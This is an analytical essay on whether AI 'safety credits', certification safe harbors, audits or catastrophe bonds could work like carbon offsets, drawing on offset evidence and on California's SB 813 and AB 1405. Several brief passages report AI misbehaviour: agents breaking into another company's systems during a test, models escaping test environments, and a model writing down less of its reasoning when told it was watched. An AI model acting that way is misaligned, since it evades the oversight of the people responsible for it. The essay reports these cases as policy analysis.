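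For forests, West and colleagues recommend a *dynamic baseline*, which is updated as similar forests outside the project change. They warn that a developer might deliberately damage the comparison forest, and that a long project might run out of suitable ones. Since November 2023, Verra has had a method under which it manages the baselines itself, so developers have less room to choose one that overstates their project's benefit. Swinfield's team wants more representative comparison forests, independent data and retrospective checks on each project. Tang's team also wants to fix forest credits rather than abandon them, according to iDiv, a German research centre involved in the study.

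The market as a whole also has new standards. *The Tiered Clinching Auction with Applications to Carbon Offset Markets* (2026) lists several, including ten Core Carbon Principles from the Integrity Council, an independent body that reviews crediting methods. In 2024 the Council refused its label to existing renewable energy methods, which affected about 236 million credits, because the methods tested additionality too loosely. The decision fits the evidence from India and China. But a label shows only that a method passed a review, and nobody has yet measured whether labelled credits deliver their claimed benefits. The forest evaluations cover the first generation of projects, so they can't show whether the new rules work.

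Romm and colleagues expect little from another round of reform. Lezak, a co-author, said in the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment's *Carbon offsets have failed for 25 years* (2025) that the failures are "not due to a few bad apples". California designed its offset programme to avoid the Clean Development Mechanism's problems, and researchers still found large-scale over-crediting. Romm and colleagues also cite a study of Chinese manufacturers that found adverse selection can persist even with near-perfect monitoring, because the regulator can't see all of a company's reasons for investing.

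One proposal is to phase out most offsets and concentrate on removing carbon from the air and storing it permanently. The baseline for removal is simpler, since hardly anyone would pay to capture carbon dioxide from the air and bury it without some reward. Removal still needs careful measurement. At Sleipner, a Norwegian gas field where companies have long stored carbon under the North Sea, faulty equipment led the operators to over-report storage by about 30 per cent between 2017 and 2021. That error is serious, but much smaller than the tenfold overstatement found in some offsets.

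I find the sceptics more persuasive on forests and the reformers more persuasive on stoves and industrial gases, where meters can provide much of the evidence. Safety credits look more like forest credits, because their value depends on what a developer would otherwise have done and on harm that may never occur.

### Do firms that buy offsets cut less themselves?

Suppose a firm emits 100 tonnes and has promised to reduce its emissions, after subtracting offsets, to 60. Cutting the first tonne costs $1, the second $2, and so on. If offsets cost $10 per tonne, the firm cuts 10 tonnes itself and buys offsets for the other 30, for a total of $355. Without offsets, it would have to cut all 40 tonnes, for $820.

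If the offsets are genuine, the atmosphere is no worse off and the firm has saved $465. If only 16 per cent are genuine, the true net figure is about 85 tonnes. Cheap offsets displace a firm's own cuts in either case, but this does much more damage if the offsets aren't genuine.

It's hard to test whether real firms behave like this. Firms with higher emissions tend to buy more offsets, so a simple comparison would make offsets look harmful even if they had no effect. Panizza and colleagues instead used an outside event that changed firms' purchases, a January 2023 press investigation that reported that most rainforest credits from the leading certifier were worthless. Prices fell sharply, total purchases stopped growing, and some firms gave up offsets altogether.

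The study's data cover 36,444 projects and link the retired credits to the firms that used them. The study matches these firms to estimates of their emissions per dollar of revenue. Among firms that had bought offsets before the scandal, it then compares those that stopped with those that continued, before and after January 2023.

Firms that stopped buying offsets reduced their direct emissions per dollar by about 12.7 per cent more than the others. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4 to 19 per cent. Even if every offset counted in full against the buyer's emissions, firms that stopped still did 7.4 per cent better, though the range is about zero to 14 per cent. The summary of Panizza and colleagues' July 2026 revision still describes the reduction in direct emissions as substantial.

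The biggest weakness is that firms chose whether to stop using offsets. easyJet, one of the paper's examples, announced in late 2022, before the January investigation, that it would give up offsets and spend the money on newer aircraft, more efficient operations and cleaner fuel. An airline that had already decided to cut its own emissions would show up in the data as one that cut them because it lost its offsets. The 7.4 per cent result makes me more suspicious of this, because the firm in the example above ends up at 60 tonnes net with or without offsets, so substitution alone can't explain why the firms that stopped also did better on the net measure.

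Firms that cut their purchases by at least 70 per cent but didn't stop showed no clear change, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one. There was also no clear difference in emissions from purchased electricity, supply-chain emissions or total emissions. Because the measure is emissions per dollar, a firm can improve it by raising its prices. Panizza and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see what the firms did to reduce emissions. They still want firms to use offsets, but only for emissions that are very hard to cut.

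Some industry reports find that companies which buy many offsets cut their emissions faster than others. Romm and colleagues reply that this correlation doesn't show that offsets caused the cuts. They add that companies which buy offsets also widely use renewable-energy certificates, which lower reported emissions without necessarily lowering real ones. They also cite a study of 89 companies that accounted for 24 per cent of the offsets retired in 2022, which found no significant difference in ambition between companies that offset and companies that don't.

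On this evidence, offsets may weaken a firm's own efforts to cut emissions, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The risk would be greater with safety credits if buying a credit cost much less than doing the safety work, as it does with carbon.

### What AI companies buy

Data centres have pushed up the big technology companies' emissions just as those companies have promised to eliminate them. Microsoft reported in 2025 that its emissions for the 2024 financial year were 23.4 per cent above their 2020 level. Google reported 11.5 million tonnes for 2024, 51 per cent more than in 2019, and that figure excludes part of its supply chain. Amazon reported 68.25 million tonnes for the same year, up 6 per cent, though much of that comes from its shops and deliveries.

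Microsoft is by far the largest buyer of carbon removal. It signed contracts for nearly 22 million tonnes in its 2024 financial year, but suppliers will deliver the removal over many years, so the contracted total does not offset Microsoft's emissions for that year. Until 2023, Google bought large volumes of cheap offsets so that it could call its operations carbon neutral. It has now turned to removal as well.

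The other companies' deals are small relative to their emissions or rely on trees. In 2023 Amazon agreed to buy 250,000 tonnes of carbon removal over ten years from a plant in Texas that captures carbon dioxide from the air. The yearly average is about 0.04 per cent of Amazon's annual emissions. In 2024 Meta agreed to buy up to 3.9 million credits by 2038 from forestry projects in Latin America. Restoring forest removes carbon from the air, unlike the projects that West and colleagues studied, but a fire could release it again.

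### Matching electricity by the year or by the hour

These companies' claims depend more on clean electricity than on offsets. Amazon, Google and Meta each say they match all their annual electricity use with renewable power. They do this by buying *renewable energy certificates*, each representing one megawatt-hour of clean generation. Some certificates come with a long-term contract for the power itself, and others are sold separately.

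The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sets the accounting rules most companies follow, requires two emissions figures for purchased electricity. The *location-based* figure uses the average emissions of the local grid. The *market-based* figure counts power covered by certificates as clean. A company with enough certificates can report almost no market-based emissions even if its data centres run largely on gas.

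Suppose a data centre uses 100 megawatt-hours every hour, or 2,400 a day. Its owner buys certificates from a solar farm that produces 300 megawatt-hours an hour for eight hours a day, also 2,400 in total. With annual matching, all the data centre's power counts as clean. With hourly matching, only the 800 megawatt-hours it uses while the solar farm is producing count. If the grid emits half a tonne per megawatt-hour the rest of the time, the other 1,600 cause 800 tonnes of emissions a day that the market-based figure leaves out.

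Annual matching can still be accurate. The solar farm sends 1,600 megawatt-hours of surplus power to the grid during the day. If that replaces gas or coal power that emits half a tonne per megawatt-hour, it avoids 800 tonnes, which equals the night's emissions. If the grid already has plenty of solar power and the surplus avoids only 0.2 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it avoids 320 tonnes and leaves 480 tonnes of the night's emissions unmatched. Annual matching gets less accurate as more companies buy solar power in the same places.

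Google reports that in 2024 it matched 100 per cent of its electricity use with renewable power over the year, but that only 66 per cent of its use was carbon-free hour by hour on the grids where it operates. The hourly figure is higher than it would otherwise be because it also counts nuclear and other clean power that was already on the grid.

Neither kind of matching shows that the purchase added any clean power. If a wind farm earns $40 per megawatt-hour from electricity and $1 from a certificate, the extra dollar is unlikely to affect whether anyone builds it, much like the credits for Indian wind farms. A contract to buy a new farm's output for 15 years is stronger evidence of added power, since it can help the developer get a loan. According to Romm and colleagues, researchers have repeatedly found that the certificates companies use don't represent real reductions in emissions. A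 2022 study in *Nature Climate Change* of 115 companies with climate targets estimated that, if they kept relying on certificates as before, 42 per cent of their promised cuts in emissions from electricity wouldn't happen.

Modelling at Princeton University suggests that annual matching does little to reduce a grid's long-run emissions, because most of the cheap solar and wind projects that companies choose would have been built anyway. Hourly matching reduces them more because it pushes companies to pay for batteries and for plants that run at night, but it also costs more.

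In October 2025 the Greenhouse Gas Protocol opened a consultation on rules that would require companies to match their electricity use hour by hour with power from a grid that could supply them. Google has championed hourly matching. Amazon and Meta belong to a group that would rather count the emissions a purchase avoids, wherever the new power plant is, because a solar farm avoids more emissions on a coal-heavy grid than on a clean one. That argument has merit, but the method requires an estimate of what would have happened without the purchase, the same kind of estimate that inflated the forest credits. The Protocol planned to publish its final rules in 2027 and asked whether companies should be able to keep using existing contracts under the old rules.

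## Safety certificates and catastrophe bonds

Clean-power certificates let a company make claims about its electricity. A safety certificate could protect an AI developer from lawsuits, which is more valuable. With a catastrophe bond, the developer would pay investors to take on part of the cost of a disaster. Both instruments are meant to give developers a financial reason to be careful, without limiting how much compute anyone uses. They depend on someone judging how careful developers are.

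### Ball's bargain

American law lets people sue a company whose carelessness injures them or damages their property, a wrong known as a *tort*. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects tort law to work badly when a customer misuses an AI model. He thinks AI will be as basic to the economy as telephone service, and victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. Judges and juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards, he argues, and victims would tend to sue the richest company involved instead of the one most at fault. He adds that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the US compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

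In Ball's alternative, a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and certify the developers that meet them. Developers could choose whether to join and which certifier to use. A certified developer would face a yearly audit, and in return nobody could sue it in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. Ball calls this protection a *safe harbor*.

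A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose the protection. The safe harbor also excludes harm from a developer's own use of its models. OpenAI, for example, could still have faced a claim after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, because the break-in did not involve misuse by a customer. The scheme therefore rewards precautions against misuse, such as the use of a model for fraud or bioweapons, and leaves existing law in place for a model that escapes from its developer's own systems.

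Ball also suggests weaker versions, in which the full protection might apply only to incidents with less than $500 million of property damage. Above that, the developer might get no protection, or only a *rebuttable presumption*, meaning the court assumes the developer took reasonable care until the victim produces evidence that it didn't. This limit would keep the threat of a lawsuit for the worst incidents. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat stops growing once the damage exceeds what the developer is worth. A developer worth $100 billion would lose the same amount in a $1 trillion disaster as in a $100 billion one.

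If developers can choose among several certifiers, they might pick the laxest. To deter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection for every developer it had certified. Suppose a lax certifier saves each client $5 million a year, and losing the protection would cost a client $50 million. A developer would still gain from using the lax certifier unless it thought the yearly chance of revocation was above 10 per cent. If serious failures are rare, developers are unlikely to expect a chance that high. The commission might also hesitate to expose most of the industry to lawsuits because of one company's failure.

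### How California dropped the legal shield

A California bill, SB 813, would have made a similar idea law. Its sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier, and Ball was a fellow there. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the first version, which went well beyond Ball's proposal. Its liability shield covered all claims for injury and property damage except those involving intentional misconduct, whether or not a customer had misused the model. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held either the company or the software's developer liable.

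In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace this defence with a rebuttable presumption for developers. The presumption would probably have helped developers much less, because someone who sues for negligence usually has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway. By January 2026 the presumption was no longer among the provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), although the analysis still referred to it when estimating court costs. In July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), McNerney agreed to a clause that only lets a court consider an audit.

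| Version of SB 813 | What it offered a developer in court | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence if the model had a certificate | Proof of intentional misconduct |
| April 2025 amendments | A presumption of due care if the model had a certificate | Evidence of carelessness |
| Law signed in September 2026 | An audit that the court can weigh | Any other evidence |

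The governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up, by January 2028, a process for designating expert auditors as *independent verification organisations*. Companies, nonprofits, universities and individuals can apply. The law creates no safety certificate for AI models and no protection from liability. Developers don't have to hire a designated auditor, and the state doesn't endorse the models these auditors assess. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to meet one of these standards doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

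AB 1405, signed the same day, regulates the auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law without registering with the agency. Registered auditors can't assess their own work or assign an audit to anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must report what they couldn't examine, describe reasonable remedies, where appropriate, for the faults they find, and keep their records for ten years. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

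AB 1405 offers developers no legal protection either. Together, the two laws could even make an audit risky for a developer. If the developer ignores a repair the auditor recommended and somebody gets hurt, the victim's lawyers may be able to use the audit report as evidence of carelessness. This risk gives audited developers a good reason to make recommended repairs, but because SB 813 makes audits voluntary, it also gives developers that suspect they have serious problems a reason not to request one.

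Other legislatures have moved towards compulsory audits. According to the Assembly committee, the Illinois legislature passed a bill in 2026 requiring large frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year. A draft federal bill would require an assessment twice a year by a licensed verification organisation. When audits are compulsory, developers don't need a safe harbor as an incentive to accept them.

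### When a certificate replaces care

The Senate Judiciary Committee feared that certified developers would do whatever the certifier checked and little else. Suppose a developer could prevent $15 million of expected damage to other people by spending $10 million a year on a better filter against misuse. If victims can recover all their losses, the developer saves a net $5 million by installing the filter. With a complete safe harbor, it saves nothing in damages and has no legal reason to install the filter unless the certifier's standard requires one.

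Ball could reply that victims seldom recover all their losses. If they recovered only a third, the developer's expected liability would be $5 million, so it wouldn't spend $10 million on the filter. A certifier could require the filter before anyone got hurt. The exception for gross negligence would also cover the worst behaviour, though probably not a decision to save money on one filter.

The effect of certification on safety therefore depends on whether the certifier demands more than the courts would. Ball wants competing certifiers to experiment with new ways of checking developers, including automated monitoring by AI. The committee expected the same competition to lower standards, because certifiers would try to attract clients. It also pointed out that no certifier can anticipate every danger from a system that keeps changing after the assessment. Consumer lawyers who opposed the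 bill argued that courts could already consider good private standards without a safe harbor. The law California enacted is close to their position.

### Who pays the auditor

A field experiment in India suggests that the committee was right to worry about certifiers who depend on their clients. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, a state that required plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution. About half the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers randomly selected the other plants, assigned them auditors at random, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

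Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. In response, the plants reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between plants.

The experiment introduced its main reforms together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. California's laws require none of them. An auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result of an assessment, but the developer can still choose and pay the auditor, and hire a different one the next year. According to CalMatters, an earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during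 the audit.

The agency can add further rules on independence, and the Gujarat results give it a good reason to do so. Anthropic proposed something similar in June 2026, suggesting government or pooled funding for evaluators so that they don't depend on any one developer. But a regulator can check a pollution reading by sending a second engineer to measure the same chimney, whereas a second AI evaluator would still have only weak tests.

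### How a catastrophe bond works

Reti and Weil proposed AI catastrophe bonds in AI Frontiers in January 2026. Insurers set prices from records of past losses, which hardly exist for advanced AI, and one disaster could cost more than any insurer can pay. Insurance companies already use catastrophe bonds to pass hurricane and earthquake risk on to investors, and Reti and Weil want AI developers to do the same with AI risk.

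A developer would issue the bond through a separate legal entity, which would hold the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors interest every year, called a *coupon*. If a disaster met the bond's conditions, the entity would use some or all of the money to pay claims, and the investors would lose that amount. Otherwise, they would get their money back when the bond ended. Because the money would already be set aside, victims could collect it even if the disaster bankrupted the developer.

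Reti and Weil assume that investors lose an average of 2 per cent of their money a year. This is a guess to illustrate the method, because nobody has measured the risk. Investors would want much more than 2 per cent, since they could lose everything and can't be sure of the odds. The article therefore adds a second amount, a multiple of the expected loss:

coupon = expected loss + (risk multiple × expected loss).

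With a multiple of 4 to 6, the coupon is 10 to 14 per cent. Bond traders usually define the multiple as the whole coupon divided by the expected loss, which would give a coupon of 8 to 12 per cent.

Under Reti and Weil's formula, a $100 million bond with a 2 per cent chance each year of losing everything and a multiple of 5 has a coupon of 12 per cent. The developer therefore pays $12 million a year for cover that pays out $2 million a year on average. Investors who bought such a bond every year for 50 years could expect to collect $600 million in coupons and lose $100 million once.

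A rich developer might prefer to keep the $12 million and bear the risk itself. Reti and Weil think some developers would want the cover because they already face lawsuits, but also suggest that regulators could require it for a licence, as with liability cover for nuclear plants. A safe harbor like Ball's would make developers even less interested in the cover, because they would have fewer claims to insure against.

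### What the coupon rewards

Reti and Weil would adjust each developer's coupon according to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score based on the developer's safety practices. If better security halves the yearly chance of a loss to 1 per cent and the index reflects this, the coupon on the $100 million bond falls from 12 to 6 per cent. The developer saves $6 million a year, so it has a reason to spend up to that much on the improvement.

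Suppose the disaster would do $50 billion of damage. Halving its probability prevents $500 million of damage a year on average, but the developer gets only $6 million of that benefit, because its reward depends on the size of the bond rather than the size of the disaster.

Larger bonds would help. Reti and Weil imagine five developers each paying about $10 million a year, which would support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million in total. Bonds on that scale would have covered at most a sixth of the damage from the Binance hack of 2026, which ptd estimates at $3 billion to $6 billion. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $5 billion within years, and at that size the same halving of risk would save developers a combined $300 million a year.

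The index matters more than the bond. A developer that passes its losses to investors has less reason to prevent them, and only a coupon that responds quickly to the developer's behaviour can reverse this. The index would rely on the same evaluations as Christoph's risk weights, and a regulator with a trustworthy index could tax developers according to their scores instead. The bond adds investors who lose money if a score is too generous, so they have a better reason to question it than a certifier who wants the developer's business next year.

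### Disasters that investors can't price

Investors would still have very little to learn from. The chance of ten years without a loss is 82 per cent if the true risk is 2 per cent a year, and 60 per cent if it is 5 per cent. Ten years without a loss would therefore hardly help them tell the two risks apart.

The price of the bond wouldn't show how much investors expect to lose. A coupon of 12 per cent could mean that they expect to lose 2 per cent a year and want six times that, or that they expect to lose 4 per cent and want three times that. Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the danger would seem to be greater than developers or regulators assume. It might also mean that investors didn't understand the contract or disliked the timing of the losses. An AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares just as the bondholders lost their money,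 whereas hurricanes have little effect on share prices. Reti and Weil reply that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

No such bet helps in a catastrophe that destroys the financial system or kills everyone. The bond couldn't pay victims, and investors would be ruined whether or not they had bought it, so they have no reason to charge for that risk. Suppose the 2 per cent risk consists of 1.5 per cent for disasters that markets survive and 0.5 per cent for those they don't. With a multiple of 5, investors would ask for 9 per cent instead of 12. A developer that removed all of the 0.5 per cent would save nothing on its coupon unless the index included a separate reward for doing so.

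Reti and Weil answer that a developer trying to lower the coupon it pays would also make extinction less likely. This is plausible for precautions such as better security, which could stop both a costly cyberattack and something much worse. It is less convincing for research on controlling systems far more capable than today's, because that research might prevent extinction without preventing any of the smaller disasters that investors worry about.

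### Warning events as triggers

A bond can pay out only for an event that its contract defines. Reti and Weil describe three possible triggers. The first is a court award, but investors and victims may wait years for the outcome, and a safe harbor for misuse would block many of the awards. The second is the total loss from AI across the industry. With this trigger, nobody has to prove which company was responsible, but careful developers share the cost of losses caused by careless ones. The third is a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to more than a set amount of resources.

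A measurable event could trigger a bond well before a catastrophe, while courts and markets still worked. This is the best available reply to the objection that nobody could collect after the end of the world. The trigger might be a model breaking out of a test environment or entering another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Such warnings are also more common than catastrophes, so investors would learn faster. If a warning event had a 20 per cent chance each year, they could expect two in a decade.

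If investors could lose the whole bond to such a likely event, the coupon under Reti and Weil's formula would be 120 per cent, which is far too expensive. But releasing only a tenth of the money after a warning would bring the expected loss back to 2 per cent and the coupon to 12 per cent.

The contract would also have to specify who gets the money. In an ordinary catastrophe bond, it goes to the company that bought the protection. If an escaped model cost its developer $5 million and the bond paid $10 million, the developer would profit from its own failure. Reti and Weil suggest moving the money into escrow, where neither side can touch it, when a technical failure occurs, and paying it out only after a court confirms liability. This prevents the windfall, but the final payment again depends on a court. The contract could instead send the money to victims or to a public fund for responding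 to AI incidents.

A developer would still have a reason to hide a warning event, because disclosing it would probably raise its next coupon. The developer may also be the only one that knows a model left its test environment. The trigger would work only if outside auditors had access to the developer's records, or if the law required developers to report such events and heavily punished those that didn't.

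## Whether added safety work can replace restraint

Few people object to more AI safety research. They disagree about whether a developer that pays for it should then be free to build more capable systems than it otherwise could. A credit scheme gives developers that freedom. So would a government that declined to slow AI down because it expected safety research to keep up. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

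1. Risks add up, so 10 units from one source and 10 from another make 20.
2. A unit of safety work removes a known amount of risk.
3. The reduction arrives before the harm it is meant to prevent.
4. It makes no difference who creates the risk.

If all four conditions hold, an offset of the right size leaves total risk unchanged, so a regulator has no reason to stop the developer that buys it. Carbon dioxide comes fairly close to meeting them, but AI risk fails each one in at least some important cases.

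### Two developers with one flaw

Suppose Elm and Fir each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them fails is 19 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). But if they train their models in the same way, and the only danger is a flaw in that method, they fail together or not at all, and the chance is 10 per cent.

Suppose Elm now pays for safety work that makes its own model perfectly safe. If the two models' failures are unrelated, the total risk falls from 19 to 10 per cent. If they share a cause, the total stays at 10 per cent because Fir's model still has the flaw, but it falls to zero if Elm publishes the fix and Fir adopts it. The same work could therefore reduce the total risk by 9 percentage points, by nothing or by 10 points. To issue the right number of credits, a regulator would have to know why advanced models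 fail before any of them had failed badly.

### Measuring the reduction, and getting it in time

A regulator's errors roughly cancel out across many unrelated projects only if its estimates are right on average, which nobody can check. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it. A project that seemed to clean up a model's reasoning might therefore have made the model safer, or it might only have made the model write less of its reasoning down.

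Timing matters more for AI than for carbon. Removing a tonne of carbon from the air next year makes up for most of the harm from emitting a tonne today, but no later safety discovery can make up for a catastrophe. Suppose a new model carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each month, and its developer has promised a method that will reduce this to zero. If the method arrives a year after the model, the chance of a catastrophe before then is about 11 per cent. Researchers may not be able to avoid the delay, since they need to test some methods on a model as capable as the one the methods are supposed to control.

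### Rivals who respond

It matters which developer expands, because its rivals react. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Suppose Elm expands, adds 10 units of risk and offsets all 10. If Fir then relaxes its safeguards to keep up, it adds 4 more units that nobody has offset. A regulator could require extra offsets to cover such reactions, but it would have to predict them.

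The argument that added safety work can replace restraint is strongest in narrow cases. If a developer gives a model a new ability that criminals could misuse and, before releasing it, adds a filter that blocks the misuse, the filter addresses the same danger in the same model. But most people would call this building the product properly, and it gives the developer no reason to expect permission to take a different risk elsewhere.

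### A model of where safety compute should come from

Gan uses numbers to examine whether a developer that needs more compute for safety research should take it from its customers or from its capabilities research.

The model follows one developer from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms the best human experts. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The developer uses 50 per cent of its compute for capabilities research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. The chance that the developer loses control of its AI along the way is 75 per cent, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan treats this as the top of a range and also runs the model at 25 per cent.

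The danger in any month is

(state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e<sup>−S</sup>.

State risk builds up for as long as a model of a given capability is in use. Step risk comes from each gain in capability, however quickly it happens. The stock of safety knowledge, S, reduces both. Their total over the whole period is H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>. If that chance is 75 per cent, H is about 1.39. Enough knowledge to halve H lowers the chance to 50 per cent, and as much knowledge again lowers it to 29 per cent. So in this model safety work reduces risk by a proportion rather than a fixed amount, which already departs from the first premise.

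Half of the normal safety learning happens without any dedicated compute, for instance when staff study models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute given to safety research. Tripling that share speeds up safety learning by about 37 per cent.

A regulator chooses the shares to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth, and no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

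If the compute comes from customers, every new capability still arrives on schedule. Each percentage point taken from capabilities research instead delays the end of that research by about three days. It also removes 25 per cent more hazard than a point taken from customers, because safety knowledge has more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that researchers free up when they finish.

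Which source is better depends on how much of that compute customers could use. If they could use all of it at once, taking compute from customers yields about a third more safety per unit of lost service. If they could use none of it, cutting research yields more, by a similar margin.

Taking a constant amount of compute from customers raises safety research's share from 5 to 14.8 per cent and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 per cent. Doing more of the safety work early is better. The best such plan that Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5 per cent halfway up the capability scale. It lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent in the less pessimistic case. Customers lose less when compute is taken early, because models are weaker then, and the knowledge gained protects against everything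 that comes later.

When Gan also lets the regulator cut capabilities research, the best plan tested lowers the chance by less than another percentage point. This appears to be good evidence that safety work can replace restraint, since most of the available risk reduction seems possible without delaying AI development.

### Why the result doesn't settle the question

Permission to slow research is worth little to the regulator in this model, because it can't afford much delay. At Gan's prices, spending its whole service budget on slower research would postpone the finish by less than three weeks if customers could use the freed compute, and by just over a month if they couldn't.

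The results change when customers can lose more. The table gives the chance of catastrophe under the best plans Gan found, starting from 75 per cent.

| Services customers may lose | All extra safety compute from customers | Research cuts also allowed, customers can use freed compute | Research cuts also allowed, customers can't use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
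| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

With the largest budget, slowing research can halve the risk that remains. But no plan in the table delays any capability by much more than five months, and the model doesn't include the options of stopping for five years or never building the final system. It therefore compares ways of paying for safety research during a fast race, and can't show whether safety research is a good substitute for a long pause.

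The result for the small budget also depends on the developer using half its compute for capabilities research. If that share is above about 64 per cent, research becomes the cheaper source of safety compute, however much compute customers can use. At 65 per cent, letting the developer cut research lowers the risk by another 8.5 points if customers can't use the freed compute. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's stock market filing of October 2026, at least 73 per cent of its spending on compute in the first half of the year went to something other than paying customers. Some of that served free users, so the research share may be lower. But Gan concludes from those accounts that extra safety compute should come from slowing capabilities work.

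One of the model's inputs also favours restraint. Gan set the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. This assumption is an interpretation of the AI Futures Project's judgment about a different policy, which would require developers to make a case that their systems are safe. Still, anyone who accepts the 51 per cent has to accept the 40 per cent too, because Gan calculated the first from the second. The assumed pause also stops the growth of compute, which a real one might not.

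A given share of safety compute seems to achieve much more when researchers have longer to use it. When Gan extends the full-speed period to 36 months and resets the danger so that the risk still starts at 75 per cent, the same sacrifice by customers reduces it to 25 per cent instead of 51. These are two different scenarios, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of slowing down.

The benefit also depends heavily on how productive safety research is. In a further exercise, Gan fixes the safety share at 14.5 per cent and keeps the underlying danger the same. At baseline productivity, the safety work cuts risk by about 17 percentage points, from 75 to 58 per cent. At a quarter of that productivity, risk starts at 98 per cent and falls by about 1.2 points. A regulator that assumed baseline productivity when the true level was a quarter of it would issue roughly 14 times as many credits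 as it should.

### What a 51 per cent risk means

Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent is a large improvement, but it still leaves catastrophe slightly more likely than not. A 14 per cent risk is still about one chance in seven. Both figures look better compared with full speed than they would against a standard of acceptable risk.

AI Futures Project gives one example of such a standard, a rule that companies must incur less than a 1 per cent existential risk each month. In Gan's scenario, progress speeds up, so the developer needs about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and only three more to finish. Three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in those last three months. Even in the case that ends at 14 per cent, the risk in those months averages at least 2.5 per cent a month, so the plan would break the rule.

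This timing also makes late safety results less useful. A discovery that halves all later danger cuts the total danger at full speed by half if it comes at the start, by three eighths if it comes in month 15, and by about a quarter if it comes in month 17.

The baseline assumes that the danger ends when the developer finishes, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. If the danger continues at its final rate and falls only as safety knowledge grows, the plan with a 14.5 per cent safety share leaves a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe. This is the harshest case and uses the pessimistic starting figures, but it shows how much the lower estimates depend on the assumption that the danger ends when the developer finishes.

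### Capping capabilities research directly

Larsen and Dean would limit the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, with auditors checking the figures. In their example of a slower company, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of compute, serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, and research that doesn't advance capabilities rises from 4 to 11 per cent.

One of AI Futures Project's August options would have a similar effect. It combines the 70 per cent minimum for outside users with a minimum of perhaps 25 per cent for published safety research. That leaves 5 per cent for everything else, in effect a very tight cap on capabilities research.

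Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the *intelligence explosion*, a period when AI improves itself very quickly, by about a year. They call the estimate rough. Two calculations show how such a cap could cause that delay.

The simpler one is based only on how quickly a company's compute grows. Going from 66 to 15 per cent divides its research compute by 4.4. If its total compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, its research compute returns to the old amount after about 13 months.

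The other uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A LessWrong post, *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, estimates how much progress slows if a company loses 90 per cent of the compute it uses for experiments, automated researchers and training. Progress at first becomes ten times slower. It then recovers somewhat as researchers find algorithms that get more from each FLOP. But with less compute, the company needs better algorithms to reach each level of capability, and further improvements get harder to find. Progress settles at about six times slower than normal, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8.

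In that model, the slowdown is the size of the cut raised to a fixed power. If a tenfold cut makes progress six times slower, a 4.4-fold cut makes it about 3.2 times slower. Six months of work would then take 19 months, a delay of just over a year. This estimate assumes that compute stays constant after the cut. Under Larsen and Dean's cap, research compute would grow with the company, so the effect would fade unless the regulator kept tightening the cap.

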